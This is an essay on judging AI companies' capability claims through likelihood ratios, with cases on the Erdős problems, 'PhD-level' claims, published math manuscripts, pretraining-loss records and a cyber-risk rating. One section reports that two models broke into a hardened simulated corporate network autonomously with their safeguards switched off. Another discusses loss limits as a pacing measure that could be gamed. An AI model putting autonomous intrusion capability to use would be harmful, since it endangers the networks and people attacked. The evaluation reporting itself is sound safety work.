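Suppose a company says that its new model can do the work of a junior engineer. Before hearing this, a listener thought there was a 20% chance that it was true, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the company would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, so her odds rise to 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of only 27%.

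Now suppose the company publishes a result that outsiders can check, such as working code for a set of tasks that someone else chose. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the company could do this if the claim were true and a 5% chance if it were false. The ratio is 16, so her odds that the claim is true rise from 1:4 to 16:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 80%.

The table shows the same calculation for 100 such claims, of which 20 are true.

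| What the company does | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Doesn't boast | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| Publishes a checkable result | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Publishes no checkable result | 4 | 76 | 5% |

When nearly every company boasts, a company's silence is more informative than a boast. The last row applies only when the company could easily have published a result. It might have good reasons to withhold one, such as a working cyberattack.

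With these probabilities, a listener who starts at even odds moves to 60% after hearing the boast, or to 94% after hearing the checkable result instead. The probabilities are guesses, and a listener who trusts the company more would get different figures. But she doesn't need exact figures to judge whether a company would have said much the same thing either way.

She also shouldn't multiply by 1.5 again for each executive who repeats the boast, if they all saw the same internal demonstration.

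### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

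Outsiders could check this easily, because a new proof and an old paper are easy to tell apart. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. In *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that Weil's post disappeared.

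Sellke's wording, "listed as open", was accurate, but a more senior person changed it to "previously unsolved", which was wrong. Executives often repeat what others have told them, so finding the original claim is more useful than finding the most senior person who repeated it.

The phrase "found solutions" can also mean either finding a paper or working out a proof. The Decoder adds that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, used it although he knew that GPT-5 had really searched the literature. That search was useful, because the solutions to old problems can be scattered through papers that use different terms for the same thing. OpenAI could have truthfully described the literature search, but it falsely claimed a discovery instead.

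### "PhD-level"

Before GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Altman told journalists that using it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student (Smith, 2025). A year earlier Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The models hadn't changed in between, so the difference suggests that executives make these comparisons loosely.

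People could check the claim that GPT-5 performed like an expert "in any topic", unlike Altman's report of what talking to a model feels like to him. The claim was false. Users posted its maps with a state called "Onegon" and its wrong answers to 5.9 = x + 5.11 (Quartz collected several). *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, compared with 16% for its rival Grok 4 and 62% for people.

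The users' mockery was unreliable too. Republic World's *‘GPT-5 Seemed Way Dumber’* (2025) reports Altman's explanation that the program that chose a model for each question had been offline for hours. If that is right, some people judged GPT-5 by answers from a weaker model. The explanation was convenient for OpenAI, but users could test it by repeating their prompts once the program was working.

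Altman's comparison had some basis, since GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models in the company's own tests on tasks from more than 40 occupations. But a doctorate suggests many abilities, including simple ones that nobody would think to test in a person who has one, so listeners may assume that GPT-5 has them too. They would have learned more about where they could use the system, though less about how Altman felt, from a claim such as "it beats our previous model at these legal tasks."

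### 722 manuscripts

A year after the Erdős episode, OpenAI made another claim about mathematics, and this time it included the papers. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Anyone who had decided after the Erdős episode to ignore the company's claims about mathematics would have been badly wrong.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawals therefore came from one mistake. The papers were specific enough for someone to find an error in them, whereas a description like "PhD-level" is too vague to check in this way.

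The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Passing that check is close to the best evidence there is that a proof is correct, because a false proof would almost never pass. A reader only has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper.

Human readers need to check the other papers, which number nearly 400. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that results without such code might contain errors. So readers knew from the start which results they could rely on and which to treat as drafts.

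OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made some progress on about 9% of them, or 372, and solved a smaller share outright. That rate is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open, but it is too low to expect a solution to any particular one. A reader who had heard only about the 372 successes could not know that.

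### The "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI rated two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical" for cyber risk. It's hard to say whether the company had more incentive to rate them higher or lower, because a "Critical" rating brings scrutiny but also advertises the models' capabilities to customers.

Here an outside body could run its own test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that the institute built with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in, so a strong model could fail the test. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

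GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A system with a true success rate of 78% would do this about one time in twenty, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do without safeguards, but not of what a customer could do to a defended company with the public version. OpenAI's rating concerned what the models can do without safeguards, so this was a suitable test of it.

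### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 Pachocki published a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text they haven't seen. He used log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Lower scores are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

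METR reanalyzed OpenAI's published figures within two days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. From these figures, METR could check OpenAI's description of the trend but not the measurements themselves.

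Outsiders then argued about the cause, which they couldn't have done if Pachocki had said only that progress was speeding up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep fall came from clearing a backlog and may not continue, and AI need not have sped up the research.

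The measurements could also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may be a problem because longer tokens are harder to predict. If the record doesn't correct for the change, it understates early progress and makes the later speed-up look too large.

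Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and that loss doesn't capture. Two broader capability indices also don't show a break like the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's possible explanation for the gap between loss and capability, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

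OpenAI's disclosure put pressure on its rivals. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that their models' loss won't cross until people can monitor the models better. Companies that now like to report low loss would then have a reason to report high loss, so a fairly trustworthy figure may become much less trustworthy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They conclude that auditors would need to inspect the training methods and data.

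### Did Google DeepMind contradict itself?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reasoned that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

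In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose the index rises by ten points every year, but this year it would have risen by only seven without AI because the easy improvements had run out. AI then accounts for three of the ten points, which is a major share, and the index still shows no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind than the October report covered.

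The two statements do conflict about causes if they concern the same gains, because the report explained its one above-trend result without mentioning help from AI. The October account deserves more weight for now, because it gave a measure and a percentage that the company may later have to defend. But outsiders can't recompute an internal index. Each statement also suited its occasion, since "no significant speed-up" reassures people who worry about losing control of AI and "a major factor" appeals to anyone hoping for faster releases.

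### Predictions with dates

Nobody seems to have systematically scored the predictions AI executives make for specific dates. Critics collect the failures and admirers collect the successes, so neither kind of list gives a success rate. A fair record would include every prediction an executive made in some period, with a rule for deciding whether each one came true.

Many of an executive's claims would be hard to judge true or false. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. That autumn he said this had happened at Anthropic and some other companies, but it clearly hadn't happened in the software industry as a whole.

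Pachocki's forecasts are hard to score. He wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and no outcome in 2027 would prove that wrong. He also expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. That condition is precise, but people could disagree about which capabilities count as transformative.

Finance chiefs' forecasts are better documented. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on more than 13,300 forecasts that finance chiefs made of US stock market returns. The ranges they gave should have contained the true return 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time. They weren't promoting a product, so a badly wrong forecast need not be dishonest. AI executives may be better or worse at predicting their own products, since they have inside knowledge but also a stake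 in the answer.

### What a false claim costs

The law can make boasts more informative by penalizing false ones. In the earlier example, the company boasted 60% of the time when the claim was false. If fear of penalties cut that to 30% and didn't change how often the company made true boasts, the likelihood ratio would double to 3, and hearing the boast would raise the listener's probability that the claim is true from 20% to 43%.

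US securities law forbids materially false statements to investors, in private companies as well as public ones. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when human workers were completing them.

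Consumer-protection law can apply to honest mistakes too, because a US company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, after independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The commission also required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

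Vague praise is legally much safer than a specific claim. Courts often treat it as puffery, the kind of sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. Public companies also have some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts made with meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Saying "98% accurate" can therefore cost a company far more than saying "feels like talking to an expert", and an executive who follows legal advice will tend to choose the second. If she gives the figure anyway and names the test behind it, she takes a legal risk that most boasts don't carry.
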